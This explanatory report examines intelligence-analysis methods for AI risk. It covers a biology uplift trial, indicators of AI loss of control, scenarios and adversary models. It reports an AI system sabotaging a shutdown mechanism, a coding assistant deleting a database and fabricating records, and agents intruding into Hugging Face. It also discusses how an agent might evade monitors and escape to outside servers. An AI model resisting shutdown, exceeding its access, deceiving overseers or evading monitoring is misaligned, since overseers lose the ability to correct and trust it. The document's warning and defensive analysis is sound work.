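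The ratings cause two further problems. ACH does not define "consistent", so one analyst may rate the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis while another rates the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, and these can differ greatly. ACH also gives no guidance on overlapping evidence, so an analyst can easily count one objection twice when two reports come from the same source. Some ACH software lets users weight evidence by grading each item's credibility and relevance, but these grades are not likelihood ratios.

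### A worked example from a biology trial

AI models do better than experts on some written biology tests, but whether they could help a novice make a biological weapon also depends on the novice's manual skill at the laboratory bench. To measure directly how much AI helps with bench work, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for an eight-week randomized trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

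Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers let 77 of them use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6 percent).

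Nine successes are too few for a precise estimate. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have been a serious hindrance or a considerable help. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results from all five tasks, which they had not planned to do before the trial. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect.

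There are at least four possible explanations for the lack of a clear gain:

- AI gave the novices no uplift.
- It helped, but the trial was too small to detect the effect.
- The models could have helped, but the novices used them poorly.
- The models were not good enough, and newer ones would help more.

The next table shows how an analyst might use ACH to compare these explanations. The evidence comes from the trial, but Hong and colleagues did not assign the ratings.

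| Evidence | No uplift | Trial too small | Poor use by novices | Newer models would help more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core tasks completed by 4 of 77 with AI and 5 of 76 without | +2 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Higher success in growing cells with AI (69% against 55%) | −1 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| AI group ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps | −1 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| No clear link between heavier AI use and success in growing cells | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
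| Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| **Inconsistency score** | **−2** | **0** | **−1** | **0** |

"Trial too small" and "newer models would help more" tie for first. Several results support the hypothesis that the trial was too small and missed a real effect. The hypothesis about newer models has no evidence against it, mainly because the trial did not test them. Under ACH's scoring rule, an explanation can rank first just because nobody has looked for evidence that might contradict it.

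The score for "no uplift" is also too low. Growing cells was one of the tasks the researchers divided into the 22 steps, so the second and third rows partly count the same success twice. If an analyst combined the two rows, "no uplift" would tie with "poor use by novices" at −1.

A more basic problem with step 1 is that the four explanations are not mutually exclusive. The trial could have been too small, the novices could have used the models poorly, and newer models could be better, all at once. An analyst would do better to ask whether the 2025 models helped, and to ask separately how much a skilled user or a newer model would add.

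Bayes' rule gives a clearer answer to the first of these questions. Nine people completed the core tasks, from two groups of almost equal size. If AI made no difference, each was about equally likely to come from either group, and the chance that exactly four came from the AI group was about 25 percent. If AI doubled the chance of success, about two-thirds of them should have come from the AI group, and the chance of exactly four was about 10 percent. The main result therefore favours no effect over a doubling by roughly 2.4 to 1.

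That is weak evidence. Someone who began with even odds between no effect and a doubling would now put the chance of no effect at about 71 percent. Someone who had thought a doubling four times as probable as no effect would still favour it, by about 5 to 3. The +2 in the table doesn't show how little the result should change a reader's mind.

The trial's size could well explain why it did not detect a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues planned it expecting about 19 percent of people without AI and 40 percent of people with it to complete the core tasks. The actual rates were much lower, which left the trial with only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The pooled estimate suggests that a modest benefit is more likely than none, and so does the advantage at intermediate steps. However, both analyses use the same participants, so they are not independent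 evidence.

The evidence on whether participants used the models poorly is mixed. They had four hours of training with AI before the trial, but 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues point out that people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, but this comparison was also imprecise. The estimated odds of success rose by a factor of 1.39 with heavier use (interval 0.71 to 2.73). The trial measured how much participants used the models, but not how skilfully.

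The trial also cannot show how much newer models would help. Two of the models it used, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out while it was under way, and developers have since released several more generations. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. They also removed some obstacles that a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Running a trial with current models would be far more informative than continuing to argue about this one.

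### The experiments on ACH

Experiments do not support Heuer's description of ACH as a "surprisingly effective, proven process". In the most informative test, 50 British analysts with an average of 14 months' experience were given the four-tribe problem. Half, chosen at random, took a half-day course in ACH and then applied it to the problem. The others solved the problem however they liked and took the course afterwards.

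Dhami and colleagues found that nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH picked the right tribe, compared with eight of the 24 who didn't. The analysts' probabilities differed from the correct ones by an average of 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Random numbers would have been off by an average of 33 points.

The four probabilities should have added up to 100 percent, since the man had to belong to one of the tribes. Their sum averaged 177 percent with ACH and 154 percent without it, though chance could explain that difference too. The groups differed much more clearly in whether they considered the tribes' sizes, which only three of the 25 ACH users did, compared with 13 of the 25 others.

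Analysts who used ACH were much better at judging which of the twelve facts were useful. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a statistical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for analysts who did not use it. But this did not make their answers more accurate, perhaps because they had no sound way to combine the facts after rating them.

Only five of the 25 analysts followed the instruction to count just the inconsistent evidence, while 19 counted supporting evidence as well, so a defender of ACH could argue that they did not really use the method. But the experiment tested what analysts do after ordinary training, which is what matters to an agency deciding whether to pay for that training. It's also not obvious that following a flawed scoring rule more closely would have improved the answers.

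Simple arithmetic helped more. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent cut the average error by 35 percent and nearly closed the gap between the groups. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61 percent. Averaging also reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount, so the reduction alone is not evidence that the analysts knew something. But averaging improved the ranking of the tribes only for the real analysts, so their answers did contain some shared knowledge.

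The tribe problem is artificial, since real analysts rarely receive exact and reliable statistics. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tried to use more realistic evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists, using background checks worded with terms such as "likely" and reports from informants of varying reliability. Participants who used ACH did no better on several tests of logical consistency than those who used no technique. This is indirect evidence about analysts' accuracy, because the participants were not intelligence analysts and consistent judgments can still be wrong.

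Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment in which ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent. They were more prone to do this when the overlap was made more obvious. This is the same error as counting the cell-growing result twice in the biology example.

Most studies of ACH have looked at confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or favour evidence for what one already believes. Karvetski and Mandel report that Martha Whitesmith's 2019 study found ACH reduced neither that bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2020), participants showed no bias towards guilt with or without ACH, so there was none for it to reduce. The participants who were supposed to use ACH also seem to have applied it badly.

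Older results are more mixed. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017), a RAND review, describes two experiments with military analysts published in 2000. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one and had little effect in the other. In a 2004 experiment by the research organisation MITRE, ACH reduced confirmation bias only among people without an intelligence background. Dhami and colleagues note that the experienced participants were less biased to begin with, and that the experiment had only 24 people.

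*Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) covers six experiments and concludes that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgments and may make them worse, although parts of it may be useful. It advises agencies not to make ACH training or use compulsory. Six experiments, some of them very small, cannot rule out a modest benefit in some settings, but there is little evidence that adopting ACH would make an AI organisation's estimates more accurate.

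IARPA has also explored alternatives to ACH through its CREATE programme, which paid university teams to build online systems where groups could set out evidence and arguments together. One team tested a structured technique that had no matrix and let supporting evidence count in a hypothesis's favour. This design avoided one of ACH's main faults, but it also means the results provide little evidence about ACH itself.

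### Checking assumptions and arguing the other side

A key assumptions check is simpler than ACH because it starts with a single judgment. The analyst lists the beliefs the judgment depends on, then examines the evidence for and against each one and what would follow if it were false. One CIA paper that Artner and colleagues examined did this for four assumptions behind a widely held view. It also considered whether any had stopped being true, and rated how confident the analysts were in each and how much the conclusion depended on it.

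The biology trial shows how such a check could help in AI work. A warning that AI will let novices make dangerous viruses may depend on the assumption that a model with a high score on a written test can also help a beginner in the lab. Superforecasters and subject experts seem to have assumed something similar when they predicted that 27 percent of people with AI would complete the core tasks, compared with 12 percent without it. In the trial, 5.2 percent of people with AI completed them, compared with 6.6 percent without it. Writing the assumption down would have pointed to an experiment that could test it, though it would not have shown that the assumption was wrong.

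Analysts can apply the same check to reassuring judgments. A company that thinks its model is safe because the model failed a dangerous task in testing assumes that the testers elicited the model's full capabilities and that outsiders will not do better with more time or better tools.

In devil's advocacy, a manager asks someone to argue against the prevailing view, whether or not that person believes the argument. The academic studies that Artner and colleagues review found that this does not necessarily make people reconsider, and sometimes makes them more confident in their original view. People may discount an argument they know was assigned, or take the exercise as proof that they have dealt with the objections. Managers at an AI company who ask a friendly colleague to argue against releasing a model could end up more attached to their plans.

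In a Team A/Team B exercise, two groups develop rival cases in full. Artner and colleagues describe a CIA paper that used one to examine a foreign country's political future. They thought the paper avoided the bland compromises of some jointly agreed papers, but it did not explain whether the analysts really disagreed or were only playing roles. It also gave readers no signs for telling which team was turning out to be right.

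Some experts think it implausible that AI systems will escape human control within the next several years, while others think it likely. Two teams, one drawn from each group, could each name the observations that would change their minds. However, this format encourages two extreme positions, and many experts hold neither.

### Transparency as the main benefit

Supporters of structured techniques can defend them even while accepting that the experiments on accuracy are disappointing. Heuer recommends ACH for controversial questions partly because it leaves an "audit trail" of what the analysts considered and how they reached their judgment. Artner and colleagues add that a reader who can see the reasoning can try different assumptions and challenge the result. In the biology table, for example, a reader who thinks heavy AI use is a poor measure of skill can change the −1 under "poor use by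 novices" to 0 and see that hypothesis move into joint first place.

Researchers at RAND looked for such benefits in 63 intelligence papers from 2013 and 2014: 29 CIA assessments, 14 National Intelligence Council products, and 20 papers from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Only 18 showed signs of a structured technique. Most of the 18 used alternative scenarios, and none visibly used ACH, though analysts may have used it in preparation without mentioning it.

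The reviewers thought that papers written with the techniques covered a wider range of outcomes and generally separated assumptions from judgments better. Many of the other papers predicted only that current trends would continue. But the reviewers knew which papers used the techniques, and they did not check whether any forecast came true. Better analysts may also be more likely to use the techniques, or managers may require them on subjects where several outcomes are plausible.

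The papers were not always transparent either. In the group of 20, most papers that used scenarios did not explain how the analysts had developed them. The experiment with British analysts raises a similar doubt about ACH. Nine of the 25 people who used it reached a final conclusion that did not match their own analysis, so an ACH table may not show how the analyst reached a decision.

Even so, the defence is stronger than the case that ACH improves accuracy, and it does not depend on ACH's scoring rule. A team could publish the table of hypotheses and evidence, leave out the totals, and give its probabilities separately. Readers could still see which explanations the team had considered and where they disagreed with the team. None of the experiments above measured whether readers find more mistakes this way, so the benefit is plausible but unproven.

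### Intelligence techniques and safety engineering in AI

Structured techniques are "not yet widely used" in AI risk assessment, according to *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that followed a conference of more than 100 AI researchers and officials. The statement adds that these techniques are often necessary for judging risks that have not yet occurred. Its list of techniques includes scenario analysis and the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Other items come from safety engineering. The list does not mention analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), key assumptions checks or devil's advocacy.

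The two traditions are easy to confuse because both produce diagrams and tables, but they help with different questions.

| Method | Tradition | What it helps people work out |
|---|---|---|
| ACH | Intelligence | Which explanation has the least evidence against it |
| Key assumptions check | Intelligence | Which beliefs would overturn a judgment if they were false |
| Fault tree | Safety engineering | Which combinations of failures could cause an accident |
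| Event tree | Safety engineering | What could follow from an initial failure |
| Bow-tie diagram | Safety engineering | Which barriers could prevent an accident or limit its harm |
| Probabilistic risk assessment | Safety engineering | How likely each path to an accident is, and how much harm it would do |

An engineer begins a fault tree with an accident and works backwards to its causes. For an AI agent to copy confidential files to an outside server, for example, the agent must attempt it, and both an automatic monitor and a human reviewer must miss the attempt. An event tree starts from the attempt and follows what happens if each safeguard works or fails. A bow-tie diagram puts the accident in the middle, with its causes and the barriers against them on one side, and its consequences and the means of limiting them on the other.

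Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely safeguards are to fail. If a monitor misses one attempt in ten and a reviewer independently misses one in ten, both will miss one in a hundred. But an AI agent that hides its actions well enough to fool the monitor may fool the reviewer too, and in the worst case the combined failure rate is one in ten. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace also deal with shared causes of failure, such as a flood that disables two pumps, but an AI agent may actively search for a way around the safeguards. Models of human attackers have to account for similar behavior.

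The numbers needed for a fault tree are also harder to obtain in AI. A valve manufacturer can test thousands of valves and count the failures, but Song and colleagues describe current measurements of AI risk as generally lacking standardisation, repeatability and precision. They add that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. A detailed fault tree whose numbers are guesses could look much more reliable than it is, though the diagram may still reveal a missing safeguard.

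ACH is better suited to establishing facts than to forecasting events that, in Kent's terms, may be unknowable. If an AI agent has sent files to an outside server, investigators might ask whether it misunderstood its instructions, pursued a goal of its own or obeyed a hidden command from an attacker. They could list those explanations in a table and look for logs that would be likely under one and unlikely under the others. To estimate the chance of another such transfer, they would need to know how often agents attempt such actions and how often each safeguard fails.

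## Scenarios, exercises and warning indicators

Indications and warning is the practice of listing in advance the observable signs that a feared event is approaching, then watching for them. US agencies developed it during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and military build-ups (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, *AI Loss of Control Risk*, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), the think tank where all three work, has adapted the method to AI.

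### How warning analysis works

The analyst first describes the feared event precisely enough that everyone would recognise it, then works back to the steps that must happen before it. For example, an army cannot invade without moving fuel, ammunition and troops towards the border. For each step, the analyst picks a sign that somebody could observe, and decides how many signs should raise the alarm. Finally, a named person has to watch for the signs and know whom to call.

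Suppose an AI company fears that one of its agents will start running on outside computers, where the company cannot stop it. The figures in this table are invented.

| Step the agent needs | Sign to watch for | Chance of seeing it in an ordinary week | Chance of seeing it in the week of a real escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain access | Requests for permissions its task does not need | 20% | 80% |
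| Move its files | Unusually large outgoing transfer | 5% | 70% |
| Find computing power | Unexplained bill for rented servers | 2% | 50% |
| Avoid notice | Gaps in the activity logs | 10% | 60% |

If the signs occur independently of one another, the company can work out what each alarm threshold would cost it.

| Signs needed to raise the alarm | False alarms | Escapes missed |
|---|---|---|
| One | about 17 a year | 1% |
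| Two | about 2 a year | 12% |
| Three | about 1 in 12 years | 44% |

No warning threshold avoids both false alarms and missed warnings. A company might accept 17 false alarms a year if it could check each one in an hour, but it would not if it had to shut down its service each time.

Even a good threshold produces mostly false alarms when the event is rare. If an escape is under way in one week out of 500, only about one in 23 alarms under the two-sign rule would be real. Staff who have investigated ten false alarms may ignore the next alarm. The actual miss rate could also be much higher than the table's figure if the agent hides its activity.

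A company can count how often each sign appears in ordinary weeks. It cannot fill in the last column by counting, because there is no record of past escapes. Cold War analysts had a similar problem with nuclear attack, but they could at least study how armies had prepared for earlier wars.

### Seven signs of loss of control

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues distinguish an indicator, which is something to watch for, from an indication, which is evidence that it is happening. In US military usage, both terms concern what an adversary intends or is able to do. IST applies them to AI systems and proposes seven indicators:

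- **Scheming:** pursuing other aims covertly while appearing to cooperate.
- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight.
- **Deception:** creating false beliefs, by misstatement or omission.
- **Self-preservation:** resisting shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, tools or help beyond what the operators allowed.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing a goal that looked right in training but proves wrong in new situations.
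- **Drift:** gradually losing safe behaviour over time.

Some of these signs are much easier to observe than others. Unexpected network connections can show that a system is trying to get resources it should not have. Scheming is an explanation of behaviour, so an observer has to infer it. In one of IST's examples, a coding assistant deleted a live database in 2025 despite repeated instructions to change nothing, then generated more than 4,000 fake user records. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues treat this as evidence of deception, self-preservation and scheming. But the assistant may have filled a gap with plausible data to finish its task, in which case a single malfunction was counted as three signs.

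The evidence cited for goal misgeneralisation includes an analysis of more than 7,700 files of AI-written code, about 12 percent of which had security flaws. Models that learn from flawed public code will write flawed code whether or not humans are close to losing control of them. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the finding gives almost no warning of a loss of control. Palisade Research's shutdown experiment is more informative because a system beyond human control would have to resist being switched off. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials, and clearer instructions reduced such behaviour in some models but did not eliminate it.

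IST grades the overall situation on a six-level scale, summarised here.

| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across deployments; two or more indicators in the same system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; concealment; measurable harm |
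| 5 | Controls have failed and harm is occurring at scale |

The difference between Levels 3 and 4 is whether people can still reverse the situation, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) with the three authors. They chose indications and warning partly because policymakers already know the method.

They also acknowledge serious limits: control might fail in a way nobody has foreseen, companies might already have deployed the systems widely by Level 4, and the systems could act faster than people can respond. The levels also do not specify who should act or what they should do. The list of indicators does not trace loss of control back to the steps it would require, so a reader cannot tell which behaviours bring it closer.

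In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) instead grade events by severity, using three levels (deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control), and tie their thresholds to a US national risk assessment. Officials could probably agree more easily on the amount of damage than on whether a system was scheming, but damage is a late warning sign.

### What the incidents of summer 2026 would have triggered

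In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute also reported incidents in which models acted against real systems without specific authorisation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* finds five of the seven indicators across these incidents (all except self-preservation and drift) and rates them Level 2.

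Other readers could use the same scale and reach a different level. The agents in the Hugging Face case were taking part in an evaluation, which suggests Level 1, but they entered another company's working systems. The scale separates tests from real use and has no level for a test that affects systems outside it. Similar behaviour at more than one developer suggests Level 3. If any single incident showed three of the five indicators, it met one of the conditions for Level 4. The wording doesn't make clear whether Level 4 requires all of its conditions or only some.

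Reversibility is a better guide here. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, and the damage disclosed at the time was limited, as Scientific American reported. That puts the incident below Level 4, however many indicators it showed. But a scale on which the same incident can be rated anywhere from 1 to 4 cannot serve as an alarm until IST settles how to apply it.

The Level 2 rating may not have been news either. IST took no position on the current level in February, but its examples already included incidents in real use, which are enough for Level 2. An official tracking only the level would have seen no change after July.

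A simpler indicator would have worked better: an outside organisation reports an intrusion that is then traced to a developer's own agents. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, Hugging Face reported the break-in five days before OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible. That the victim raised the alarm before the developer suggests that the weak point was the last step of the method, having someone watch for the signs.

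### Scenarios for finding what the list leaves out

A list of warning signs covers only the routes to disaster that somebody has thought of. Analysts can think of more by using scenario analysis, in which they pick a few important uncertainties, combine them into contrasting futures and ask what they would need to do in each.

In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from industry. The scenarios are based on three variables from Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios*: how fast AI capabilities grow, how reliably people can control the systems, and how many developers are at the frontier and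 how far apart they are.

The organisers offered five scenarios for 2030. In the mildest, progress stalls, control improves, and the main danger is misuse. In the next, AI approaches human ability and stays mostly controllable, but people gradually hand over their decisions to it. The other three involve superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In one, rivals each control a superintelligence and might go to war. In another, a single actor controls it and might become a tyrant. In the last, nobody controls it and humanity's survival is at risk.

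Five rates of progress, two levels of control and three patterns of competition give 30 possible combinations. Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose five scenarios to bring out neglected risks, which is sensible but can leave gaps. None of the five centres on AI that escapes its controls without being superintelligent, which is roughly what happened in summer 2026. Putting all 30 combinations in a grid and giving a reason for each omission would have been an easy way to notice this.

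### RAND's study of extinction

A RAND team started from human extinction and asked how AI could cause it. The team examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and geoengineering (deliberate, large-scale change to the climate). Michael Vermeer, the study's first author, described the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He considered pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns than AI doom, but the team put its scepticism aside for the exercise.

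Extinction is a demanding standard, because a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of the world's roughly eight billion people would still leave about 800,000 survivors. To cause extinction, an AI system would have to continue the attack after society had collapsed. Vermeer concluded that it would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to win human help and hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without people.

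The researchers found that extinction through AI was possible but extremely difficult, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. This is a judgment about feasibility, not a probability estimate. It covers only three pathways, so it cannot rule out others, and it does not address disasters short of extinction, such as one that killed a billion people.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the study gets the order of events wrong. Once people had permanently lost control, an AI system would not need to act quickly or find one overwhelming weapon. It could cause extinction slowly, with methods no more advanced than those of past genocides. If so, 800,000 people surviving an initial catastrophe would not rule out extinction. But the objection assumes that AI could take and keep control of the world, which is the hardest part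 to establish. The scenario also fits two of Vermeer's conditions, since a system in lasting control would already command the physical systems and be able to run without human help.

The four conditions are more useful than the verdict for drawing up a list of warning signs, because they are derived by working back from a named event, as the method requires. The last condition, that AI could survive without people, should also be visible well in advance, because machines would first have to be able to maintain power stations and replace worn-out computer chips.

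### What exercises can reveal

In a tabletop exercise, people play the officials and managers who would handle a crisis. The organisers give them news of the crisis in stages and record what they decide. To learn what affects those decisions, organisers can repeat the exercise with one detail changed, such as whether the AI company admits responsibility on the first day or the fifth.

Members of IST's working group, who came from AI companies, research organisations and policy institutes, suspected that policymakers had little idea what loss of control could involve. IST ran two exercises with elements of a loss-of-control incident to test this. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the exercises confirmed a gap in knowledge and perception, but they do not measure it. Because the exercises were also designed to test something the members already believed, the result is best treated as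 a reason to brief officials.

An exercise cannot show how likely a crisis is, because the organisers have decided that it will happen. If seven out of ten teams wait a day before telling the government about a runaway agent, that is evidence about how such people reason in that situation, although they know it is a game.

Some findings from an exercise don't depend on how likely the scenario is. For example, if no participant knows who can order a data centre to shut down, a single session is enough to reveal that gap.

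### Whether vivid stories seem more likely

The main objection to scenarios is that a detailed story makes an event feel more probable than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. A second group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations. The second group's estimates were more than three times as high, although a break that comes with an invasion cannot be more probable than a break for any reason.

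AI scenarios are open to the same error. Each added detail, such as the name of a company or the month of a breakthrough, makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as described.

Defenders reply that scenarios are for finding gaps. Cass-Beggs and da Mota explicitly set likelihood aside and invite readers to ask of each future, "What if they occurred?" This is a good answer when the product is a list of missing plans, but it is less convincing when the product is advice that calls for large sacrifices. Their report also recommends preventing anyone from developing human-level AI or superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable, and how much to give up for that depends partly on how likely the danger is. They support their concern with the pace of progress and expert opinion, which are the right kind of evidence. But officials who have just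 spent a day working through the scenarios may not weigh that evidence calmly.

Organisers could reduce the problem by asking people who will not take part to estimate, before the exercise, the probability of both the general event and the detailed story. Forecasting tournaments are one source of such estimates.

### The warning about a failure of imagination

Neglect can also distort judgment, since officials who have never pictured an event may give it no probability at all. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 called this a "failure of imagination". The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) quotes Benjamin Buchanan, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, who told Congress that AI presents a similar challenge because the technology is advancing faster than institutions adapt and private companies hold the most important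 information. IANS's *US panel flags emerging terrorism threats* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman, Rick Crawford, also said the country could not repeat that failure.

The original commission wanted agencies to make imagination routine by running exercises in which analysts think like an attacker and by developing sets of warning indicators. The committee's remedy for AI is less specific. It asks intelligence agencies and policymakers to consider carefully how to keep AI tools from terrorists and other rogue actors. It also wants the agencies to adopt advanced AI faster for collection, analysis and warning, with rigorous testing, human oversight and protection for civil liberties.

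Gizmodo complained that the committee offered no specific measure to prevent an AI disaster. This is a fair criticism of the AI recommendation, which also addresses only people who misuse AI. It does not mention systems that act without instructions, although the committee published it almost six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure.

The committee's separate recommendation that agencies study why they were right, as well as why they were wrong, would do more for warning analysis. Reviewers would ask whether evidence existed that could have disproved a theory, and how analysts would have read the same reports about a different country. An AI company could apply the second question by reading the logs of a minor incident as though they came from a competitor's model.

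A failure of imagination was also only part of the problem in 2001. In his testimony to the committee, *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11*, Hoffman questions whether the attacks were fundamentally an intelligence failure, since the president's August 2001 briefing was the 36th such warning. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* raises a similar concern, describing warning signs that researchers have already seen in advanced models and a risk that remains unaddressed.

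A former head of the US cyber defence agency CISA proposes a more specific remedy in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). Every week, AI companies and senior security officials would review incidents, near misses and new capabilities. They would write down the most plausible scenarios, the evidence for and against each, and what to do. One White House official would be accountable for acting on the result, which would fill the gap in IST's levels.

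The proposal's guiding question is about the most dangerous plausible explanation for the signals. This encourages the bias towards vivid stories, though the demand for evidence on both sides should restrain it. The case for the council also rests on warnings that people ignored before three disasters: the Challenger explosion, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima accident. To set a sensible threshold, the council would need to know how many equally alarming warnings came to nothing.

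## Models of hostile actors

Analysts can choose warning signs more easily when they know whose preparations to look for. An adversary model describes who might cause harm, and with what aims, resources and methods. Security analysts commonly divide it into intent, capability and opportunity. If a criminal group wants to lock a hospital's computers and demand a ransom, its intent is to make money, and its capability is the skill, staff and software it can use in the attack. It has an opportunity if the hospital has left a server unprotected and the group can get access to any AI model it plans to use.

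A hostile group needs capability, intent and opportunity to attack, so defenders can work on whichever is easiest to remove. A developer that closes the group's accounts, or trains its model to refuse requests for attack code, reduces the opportunity. Police who arrest members of similar groups may weaken the group's intent. Tests of an AI model mostly show how much it could add to an attacker's capability, so a high score is not evidence that anyone will attack.

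Intent is usually the hardest part of a threat to establish, because it can change quickly and leaves little physical trace. Analysts may be tempted to infer capability from intent, as they did before the Iraq war, when they relied on a reasonable view of Saddam Hussein's aims in place of evidence about his weapons. They may also make the opposite mistake and assume that an opponent plans to do everything it is able to do.

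### Dividing an attack into stages

A cyberattack usually takes several steps, and an analyst who lists them can ask where AI would help the attacker most. Lockheed Martin, the defence company, calls its list of steps the Cyber Kill Chain. MITRE's more detailed catalogue, ATT&CK, groups attackers' methods under 14 tactics, or immediate objectives, such as getting into a network, moving between its machines and removing data. Attackers can skip tactics, repeat them or use them in a different order.

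AI help raises an attack's chance of success most when it applies to the hardest step. If an attack has four independent steps, three with a 90 percent chance of success and one with a 10 percent chance, the whole attack succeeds about 7 percent of the time. AI that made the three easy steps certain would raise that only to 10 percent, while AI that doubled the hard step's chance to 20 percent would raise it to about 15 percent. A model could therefore do well on a broad hacking test but give attackers little uplift, or give them a lot by improving at one narrow skill that the hard step requires.

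Attackers may also have several ways to complete a step. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) distinguish three cases in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study led by the AI risk organisation SaferAI. If two independent techniques work 30 and 40 percent of the time, an attacker who needs both to work succeeds 12 percent of the time. An attacker who needs only one to work succeeds at most 40 percent of the time if there is time to try only one, and 58 percent if there is time to try both. AI could therefore help an attacker by saving time, even if it improved neither technique.

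### RAND's five tiers of attacker

How much security a company needs depends on whom it wants to keep out. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, considers this problem for model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's supervision. The report divides hacking operations into five tiers of "operational capacity".

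Murray and colleagues used the same tiers for nine attack scenarios, which the last column summarises.

| Tier | Who could mount the operation | Scenarios in the SaferAI study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Fraud through deceptive business emails |
| 2 | Opportunistic professional criminals | Data theft with bought passwords; break-ins through phishing and password-stealing software |
| 3 | Organised crime groups and insiders | Flooding a service with traffic; ransomware against small and large firms |
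| 4 | Leading state institutions, in ordinary operations | Sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites |
| 5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | Espionage |

The tiers describe operations rather than actors. A powerful state can run a cheap operation against a minor target and save its best methods for a few important ones. An AI company therefore has to consider both what a state can do and how badly it wants the company's model.

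The RAND team identified 38 distinct ways to attack model weights and estimated how feasible each would be for different attackers, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The team also defined five security levels to match the tiers of attacker. Level 1 should stop amateurs and level 3 should stop crime syndicates or insiders, according to *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI.

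*SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes Level 5 as protection that "could plausibly thwart" a top-priority operation by the world's most capable institutions. These institutions have state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. The word "plausibly" is needed because a company cannot test its defences against techniques it has never seen.

RAND researchers have since applied the approach to algorithmic insights, the research ideas behind advanced models. These are harder to protect than a file of weights because an employee can reveal one in a short conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways to attack them and describes the security a company would probably need against each tier, but leaves the choice of tier to the company.

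Company safety frameworks tend to start from the model instead of the attacker. A developer tests for a dangerous capability and adds protections if the result crosses a threshold. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that these protections can include a particular level of information security. The security level then determines which attackers the company tries to stop. A company that chose RAND's level 3 for a new model would plan to stop crime groups but accept that a determined state might succeed.

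According to Jackson and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires developers to assess risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither a damage threshold like this nor a capability threshold determines which attackers a company should prepare for. If a framework promises only "strong security", readers can't tell which attackers the company is preparing for.

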